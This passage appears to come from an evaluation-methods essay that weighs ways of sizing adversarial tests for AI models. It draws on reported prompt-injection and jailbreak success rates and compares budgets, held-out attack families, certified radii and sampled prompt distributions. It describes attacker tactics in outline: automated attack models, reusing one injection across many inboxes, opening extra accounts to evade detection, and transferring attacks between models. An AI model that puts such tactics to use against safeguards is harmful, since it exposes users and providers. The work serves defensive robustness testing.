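| Model | Fixed attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: successful attempts |
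|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% |

The models rank in a different order in each column. Opus 5 is the most robust of the three against the earlier attacker and the least robust against the stronger one. The fixed benchmark uses different scenarios, so its figures are not directly comparable with the rest. Safety filters also passed many requests for the two Fable models to the older Opus 4.8, so their results describe the whole systems, not the Fable models alone.

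Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker on the same scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the models in the table. It had therefore adapted to the tasks but not to those models, while a real attacker could adapt to a model without having trained on the tasks. An additional safeguard, which inspects what the agent reads, cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

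OpenAI has also moved away from fixed tests. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, and describes a model trained to attack other models. This model succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's figures in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). Both attacked the same kind of system, so an evaluator who had relied on the human testers would have reported less than a sixth of the model's success rate.

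### What slices would have predicted

We can use these results to check how a slice-based radius would have performed. Neither Anthropic nor Franco made the calculations below, which are based on the published figures. The calculations use distances in outcomes, so the worst-case score is the pooled success rate plus the radius.

The fixed benchmark for Fable 5.1 has three natural slices. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The overall rate was 1.0%. If the radius is the largest difference between any two slices, 4.1 points, the worst-case score is 1.0 + 4.1 = 5.1%.

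In coding, the earlier automated attacker succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts, and its rate over 15 attempts can only be higher. The evaluator would have had to multiply the radius by 2.0 to reach 9.26%, and by 13.6 to reach the stronger attacker's 56.87%. The slices and the system were the same in both cases, so the almost sevenfold increase in the multiplier came from Gray Swan building a better attacker.

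A fairer test might use attacks as the slices, such as Franco's six templates, each of which covers all 7,826 requests. Together the templates had 80 successes against Opus 4.8. Even if all 80 came from one template, its success rate would be 1.02%, so the largest difference between templates can't exceed 1.02 percentage points. Adding this to the pooled rate of 0.17% gives a worst-case score of at most 1.2%, but the adaptive search reached 8.5%. The multiplier would have had to be at least 8 to match that. For Fable 5, the worst-case score is at most 0.25% and the search reached 5.0%, so the multiplier would have had to be at least 23.

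This is partly because the search could try several prompts per request. But an evaluator with only the template results would have had no reason to choose a multiplier of 8 for one model and 23 for the other. Fable 5 needed the larger multiplier because the templates hardly ever worked on it. A developer who has trained a model to resist well-known attacks will see low success rates on every slice, and these make the radius small.

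Distances between prompt texts might have given larger radii, but they would be useful only with a ground cost that tracks the chance of failure.

### Costs, routine misuse and stable attacks

A defender of slice benchmarking could reply that these tests exaggerate the threat. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

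Detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%. If each failed attempt also has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is at most 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or 9.1%, however many attempts the attacker planned. With no risk of closure, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance. But an attacker who can open ten accounts can get back to 61%.

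Attackers can also practise on other systems, where the provider can't see them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke each model at least once. Some families of attacks worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, though the reverse was not true. A successful prompt injection is also easy to reuse. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Costs therefore reduce the number of attempts against a particular system, but they don't keep the attacker's prompts within the distance between ordinary slices.

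A second reply is that a fixed test is realistic for many people who misuse a system, because they don't adapt. They type a harmful request, perhaps with a template they found online, and give up when the model refuses. Franco's results suggest that recent models resist such people well. This reply is plausible, but if one adaptive attacker in a thousand obtains something dangerous, the failure of the other 999 doesn't reduce the harm that one can do.

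The same transfer between models supports a third reply, that hostile traffic may be stable enough to sample. If attacks keep working across models and tasks, this month's attacks are evidence about next month's, and an evaluator could compare months as slices. But Anthropic cautions that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not, because people tailor many attacks to a particular model. A sample of attacks on an old model may therefore make its successor look safer than it is. Defences also change the traffic, because once a developer blocks the common attacks, people who still want a failure have a reason to look for new ones.

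### Ordinary drift, routine misuse and adaptive attack

Slice benchmarking is still a reasonable way to set the radius for ordinary drift, such as a release in a new language or a gradual change in topics, if the slices resemble the expected change. This is because nobody is choosing prompts to make the model fail.

For routine misuse, an evaluator can use the rule to estimate the failure rate over all traffic if the data include hostile prompts. Suppose that hostile prompts made up 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4% of traffic in five equally busy months, and that the system fails on 10% of hostile prompts and no others. The pooled hostile share is 2%, and the furthest month is 2 percentage points away. If the distance between hostile and ordinary prompts is 1, a radius of 0.02 allows the hostile share to reach 4%. The system then fails on at most 0.4% of traffic if the hostile prompts stay of the same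 kind. If attackers switch to prompts that always succeed, it fails on 4% of traffic with the same hostile share. The 0.4% figure is therefore a sensible planning estimate only while the misuse stays routine.

The argument for transfer fails at its third step when the attacker adapts. The worst-case formula still applies to any attacker inside the ball, but differences between slices are no evidence that an attacker will stay there, and the published results would have required multipliers from 2 to at least 23. A limit on traffic as a whole also would not determine how often one person succeeds after many attempts. An evaluator needs to base the size of this test on what an attacker can do, including how many attempts they can make and what they can learn from each reply.

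## Other ways to set the size of an adversarial evaluation

An evaluator who doesn't trust slices to show how far an attacker will go has at least six other ways to decide how severe the test should be. Some limit the attacker differently, and others leave the limit unspecified or replace it with a sample.

### Reporting the break-even radius

The evaluator can report how large the radius would have to be for the system to fail, instead of fixing the radius in advance. For treatment policies, Adjaho and Christensen suggest finding the largest radius ε at which worst-case welfare still reaches a stated level. The counterpart for an AI system is the break-even radius, the largest radius at which worst-case failures stay within a stated limit.

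In the earlier safety test, the system fails on 1% of prompts, another 9% lie at distance 0.2 from a failure, and the remaining 90% lie at distance 1. Converting all of the 9% group to failures raises the failure rate to 10% and requires a radius of 0.018. Reaching 20% requires converting another 10% of prompts at distance 1, which brings the total radius to 0.118. Suppose the furthest slice lies 0.03 from the pool.

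| Limit on failures | Break-even radius | Multiple of the slice distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.118 | 3.9 |

A shift smaller than the one already seen between slices could break the 10% limit, while breaking the 20% limit would take a shift almost four times as large. The apparent margin of safety therefore depends heavily on the limit, so evaluators have to choose it before they see the curve.

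An evaluator can compare two options without setting a limit on the radius. In one of Adjaho and Christensen's invented populations, the most robust policy treats only some people when the radius ε is below 5/14 (about 0.36) and treats everyone when ε is larger. An evaluator could likewise report the radius at which the ranking of two AI systems reverses.

The break-even radius is too large if testers have missed failures. If the 90% group is actually 0.5 from a failure, the radius for the 20% limit falls from 0.118 to 0.068. The radius also doesn't show whether an attacker can move that far.

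### Giving the attacker a budget

An evaluator can also limit the attacker's resources instead of the distance between prompts. The evaluator sets a maximum number of attempts, amount of time or sum of money, and reports how often the attack succeeds within that limit. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) traces this idea to the "work factor" in classical security, the effort needed to break a system when the attacker knows its design. The paper treats jailbreak risk as a function of the attacker's computing power.

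Budgets also make comparisons between attacks fairer. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so one attack may query the target far more often than another. It compares attacks under a shared limit on calls to the target. A provider could base this limit on how readily it closes accounts. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of closing the account, as assumed earlier, an account lasts 100 failed attempts on average, so ten accounts give a budget of about 1,000.

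*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the budget in dollars. It estimates what an attacker would spend on queries before finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the harmful requests in a domain. The attacker works through a pool of candidates, screening each one cheaply before paying for a full test. Counting ten variants of one working idea separately would make a model look more exposed than it is, so the estimate has to allow for duplicates. If an attacker tries 100 distinct ideas in random order and only one works, finding it takes 50.5 tries on average. If ten work, finding the first takes 9.2. At an invented price of $3 per try, the average costs are about $152 and $28.

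The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long experts take to break a model's safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. A test that recorded only whether experts could break each model would have given both models the same result. Computer Weekly reports that the institute's search times rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations.

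A budget can have a break-even point too. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) studies detectors that decide whether a response confirms a security flaw, and lets an attacker fake a confirmation by writing part of the response. The budget is the share of the text the attacker may write. The paper defines a breakpoint as the smallest share at which the rate of false confirmations gets halfway from its lowest to its highest value. The breakpoint is useful for describing one detector but can mislead in comparisons between detectors. A detector whose false confirmation rate rises from 0% to 4% reaches its breakpoint when the rate is 2%, while one whose rate rises from 0% to 100% reaches it when the rate is 50%. A regulator would need the budget at which each detector's rate crosses the same limit.

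A budget's main weakness is that it doesn't fix the attacker's skill. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran several versions of one attack for 100 search steps each against Llama-3-8B with a filter for unnatural text. The full version succeeded 88.0% of the time. A version that ignored the filter during its search succeeded 8.0% of the time, and one that split text into tokens differently in the search and the final test succeeded 9.3% of the time. Raising the budget to 500 steps brought the full version to 99.3%, so either design mistake changed the success rate far more than a fivefold increase in budget did.

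A budgeted test can cover adaptive attackers if the testers adapt to the system themselves. But it only measures what those testers achieved, and someone with the same budget and a better idea may do more damage.

### Leaving out one family of attacks

An evaluator can group attacks into families by technique and treat each family as a slice. In leave-one-family-out testing, developers build a defence without seeing one family, test it on that family, and repeat this for each family.

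*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares two ways of splitting data to test detectors that protect AI agents. Ordinary random splits put every kind of attack in both the training and test data, so the paper treats the result as a measure of how well the detector fits the data. The other design holds out one of seven attack families entirely, and the paper regards this result as the relevant one for deployment.

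The gap between the miss rates on random splits and on held-out attack families can serve as an allowance for new attacks. Suppose a detector misses 2% of attacks in random splits, 6% in the average held-out family and 15% in the worst one. An evaluator who plans for a new family as difficult as the worst would add 13 percentage points to the random-split miss rate.

Excellent results on a few held-out attack families don't rule out a harder one. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. When trained on three families and tested on the fourth, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms. Its worst result was 99.90%. But with only four families tested, a fifth would have up to about a one in five chance of being harder than all of them, if it were exchangeable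 with them.

Other detectors vary much more between attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random safe input, so guessing would score 0.5. In one set of results, the MirrorCheck detector scored 0.92 on one attack and between 0.36 and 0.51 on four others. Its average without the hardest attack was 0.59, which would have been a poor forecast of its score of 0.36 on that attack.

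Families could count as exchangeable if the same process produced all of them, including the next one. For example, contest organisers might ask many teams to design attacks independently, before any team sees the defence. Another team recruited the same way would then provide one more draw from that process.

Variants of one technique also have to be counted as a single family. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on 12 jailbreak families, but three are variants of one persuasion technique, two use a language model to refine prompts and two add suffixes to them. Grouping these leaves eight techniques, so the chance that an exchangeable new one is harder than all the others rises from 1 in 13 to 1 in 9. Holding out one persuasion variant would also leave its two close relatives in the training data.

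Families may differ in their requests as well as their techniques, so an evaluator could mistake an unusual request for an unusual technique. The prompts in one of the 12 families all made the same underlying request. To check for this mistake, the researchers built 850 new prompts that applied the family's technique to different requests.

Exchangeability fails when people invent a new attack family because the existing ones no longer work. They choose the new family for its success against the current defence, so it doesn't come from the same process as the earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues built adaptive attacks of this kind, and a held-out test on older attacks could not have predicted how often the new ones would succeed.

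### Sampling from a stated distribution of prompts

An evaluator can also define a distribution of adversarial prompts, sample from it and calculate a confidence interval. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for five open models. Its privacy test puts each of 50 requests for email addresses in 200 adversarial contexts, making 10,000 prompts. Each context combines a persona, such as an assistant repairing a database, with randomly added sentences that pressure the model to comply.

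They draw 300 of these prompts. For each one, their program BEAVER explores the model's possible responses token by token, starting with the most probable, and separately adds up the probability of responses that break a rule and of those that follow it. The rule-breaking total is a firm lower limit on the probability of a violation, and adding the probability of all unexplored responses gives a firm upper limit. In the privacy test, a violation is any response containing one of 3,294 addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron. A prompt counts as risky if its lower limit exceeds 10%.

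Between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts were risky, depending on the model. For each model taken separately, at least 42% of the contexts in the distribution are risky, with 95% confidence. The 99% confidence bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues calculate imply, with at least 97.5% confidence, that this share is at least 40% for all five models at once.

The true risk can exceed the upper end of such an interval, because the method counts unclassified prompts as not risky. In a separate test of insecure code, the program classified 103 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 54 as safe, and could not classify 143. The published interval for the risky share is 29% to 40%. But the 54 safe prompts show only that at least 14% of the distribution is safe, so the true risky share could be as high as 86%. The method is therefore better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. It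 also needs the model's token probabilities, which outside evaluators usually can't get for commercial models.

The 42% figure depends on how Wadhwa and colleagues wrote the distribution. All the privacy contexts use the same persona, and a different persona might give a very different figure. An attacker also doesn't have to sample at random, and can keep using whichever context works. If risky contexts were spread evenly across requests, even an attacker trying contexts at random would need only 2.4 or fewer on average to find a risky one.

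PAC-Bayes certificates give an upper limit instead, but on a different quantity. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives an upper limit on the error rate of safety judges, which are models that classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. The limit depends on the judge's error rate on its training examples, the number of examples and the number of bits needed to describe what training changed in the judge. A change that takes few bits to describe can't encode many memorised examples, so the training error is a better guide to future errors.

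Suppose a judge makes errors on 10% of 792 training examples. With Lamb and colleagues' formula, an 80-bit change gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 27% at 95% confidence, and a 576-bit change gives about 59%. The same error rate on only 100 held-out examples would give about 16%. The certificate is therefore most useful to developers who can't spare any labelled data for a separate test. In the paper's largest experiment, with about 300,000 examples, the most compact changes gave limits between 16.9% and 22.6% for five judges, while standard fine-tuning gave only the trivial limit of 100%.

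Lamb and colleagues require the examples to be independent draws from the distribution the judge will be used on. The sample can include attacks, but a change in the prompts, the system prompt or the model that writes the answers requires a new certificate. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who changes tactics after release.

### Certified radii around single prompts

A certified radius guarantees that a system's decision about one prompt will stay the same if an attacker changes no more than a given number of tokens. Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which label prompts as harmful or harmless. In one version, the detector scores many copies of a prompt, each with random tokens masked, and averages the scores.

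Suppose the defence masks each token with probability β and an attacker changes d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks hide all the changes, and the altered prompt looks the same as the original. The score can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d. If the detector flags prompts with a score of at least τ, a harmful prompt stays flagged after d changes whenever

$$\text{original score}\ \ge\ \tau+1-\beta^d.$$

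Chen and colleagues use β = 0.1 and τ = 0.000046 when an attacker may change tokens anywhere in the prompt. With these values, certifying a prompt against one changed token requires an original score of just over 90%, two changed tokens require just over 99%, and four require about 99.995%. Five would require more than 100%, so this method cannot certify a radius above four for any prompt.

The formula can also give a radius of zero. At τ = 0.5, certifying even one changed token would require a score of 140%. At τ = 0.1, it would require exactly 100%, which no finite sample can establish. Chen and colleagues report that the average certified radius fell to zero at both thresholds. Masking too many tokens can also reduce the radius to zero, because too little of the prompt remains for the detector to classify it as harmful.

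At the threshold of 0.000046, the detector flags a prompt if about one masked copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on a set of harmless prompts, but they don't treat this as an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

For 50 harmful requests, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens when the defence replaced tokens at random instead of masking them. The researchers' annotations suggest that about three well-chosen changes are enough to remove the harmful meaning from an average request, so a much larger radius would cover prompts that are no longer harmful. When the defence left the first ten tokens unchanged and randomised the rest of the prompt and some added padding, a Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. This radius counts only substitutions within the randomised region, so it doesn't guarantee that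 the detector withstands any six added tokens.

Certified radii can provide a lower limit on the distance to failure, which a worst-case score usually lacks. Suppose every harmful prompt in a test has a certified radius of two, so getting past the detector takes at least three substitutions. If an adversary can make an average of 0.3 substitutions per prompt, at most 0.3/3 = 10% of the prompts can get past it. This calculation combines the certificates with the pass-or-fail formula and is not a result from Chen and colleagues. Each of their certificates has a separate 99% confidence level, so with 50 prompts a few could be wrong.

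The guarantee covers any attacker, including an adaptive one, but only within the certified radius. Many paraphrases fall outside it because they change far more than two tokens, and Chen and colleagues' attack adds 20. That attack broke nearly all the non-randomised defences, but three randomised ones still led to refusals for 62% to 88% of prompts. Chen and colleagues consider these figures too optimistic, because randomness can stop an attack from finding failures that exist.

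Some certificates also depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, has a guarantee that assumes an attack always fails once enough characters in its suffix change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate declines gradually as more characters change. They replace the assumption with a tolerated success rate, which the user estimates from attack data. In one of their fitted curves, the success rate levels off at 4.3%, so no number of changed characters would satisfy a tolerance of 4%. Their guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random copies, and the fitted curve may not hold for new attacks.

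### Learning a damaging distribution

Evaluators sometimes know how large a change to an input could be but not which changes are likely. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to generate random noise that makes an image classifier fail as often as possible. It limits how much each pixel can change and restricts the noise to a mixture of a few bell-shaped distributions.

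The table gives the share of images that one small classifier still recognised, out of those it initially classified correctly. The limit is the largest change allowed to a pixel's colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Limit per pixel | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Attack on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.05% |

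Learned noise reveals weaknesses that uniform noise does not, but it does much less damage than an attack designed for each image. At the limit of 16, a stronger set of attacks reduced the share to 0.00%. Wang and colleagues intend their method for unknown natural noise and unsophisticated attackers, and present it as a complement to adversarial testing.

The search may also miss the worst distribution in its own class. With a per-pixel limit of 16, noise that depended only on the type of object in the image reduced the share to 64.9%. Noise that could also depend on the image itself should have done at least as much damage, but it reduced the share only to 76.3%. The failure rate under learned noise is therefore a lower bound on the worst case in the class, apart from sampling error. The method also doesn't determine how large a region to search, because the evaluator still has to choose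 the per-pixel limit.

One could similarly train a language model to write damaging prompts, as Yu and colleagues did with paraphrases. The result would again depend on which prompts the model could write and how well it searched.

### The six methods compared

Attacker budgets and certified radii give the most direct information about adaptive attackers. Testing within an attacker budget can find failures but can't rule out others. A certified radius can rule out failures, but only for small changes.

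| Method | What sets the size | Does it cover an adaptive attacker? | What the evaluator must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even radius | The limit on failures | Only if the attacker's prompts stay within the radius | The ground cost and the distances to failure are correct |
| Attacker budget | Attempts, time, money or computing power | Yes, up to the testers' skill | Real attackers have no better methods and no larger budget |
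| Leave-one-family-out | The loss of performance on unseen families | No | The next family comes from the same process as the others |
| Stated prompt distribution | The written distribution, with a margin for sampling error | No, unless the attacker's prompts follow that distribution | The distribution resembles the prompts in use |
| Certified radius | The number of changes that the proof allows | Yes, within the radius | The attacker makes few changes, and the threshold is usable in practice |
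| Learned distribution | A limit on each change and a class of distributions | Only partly | The class is broad enough and the search comes close to its worst member |
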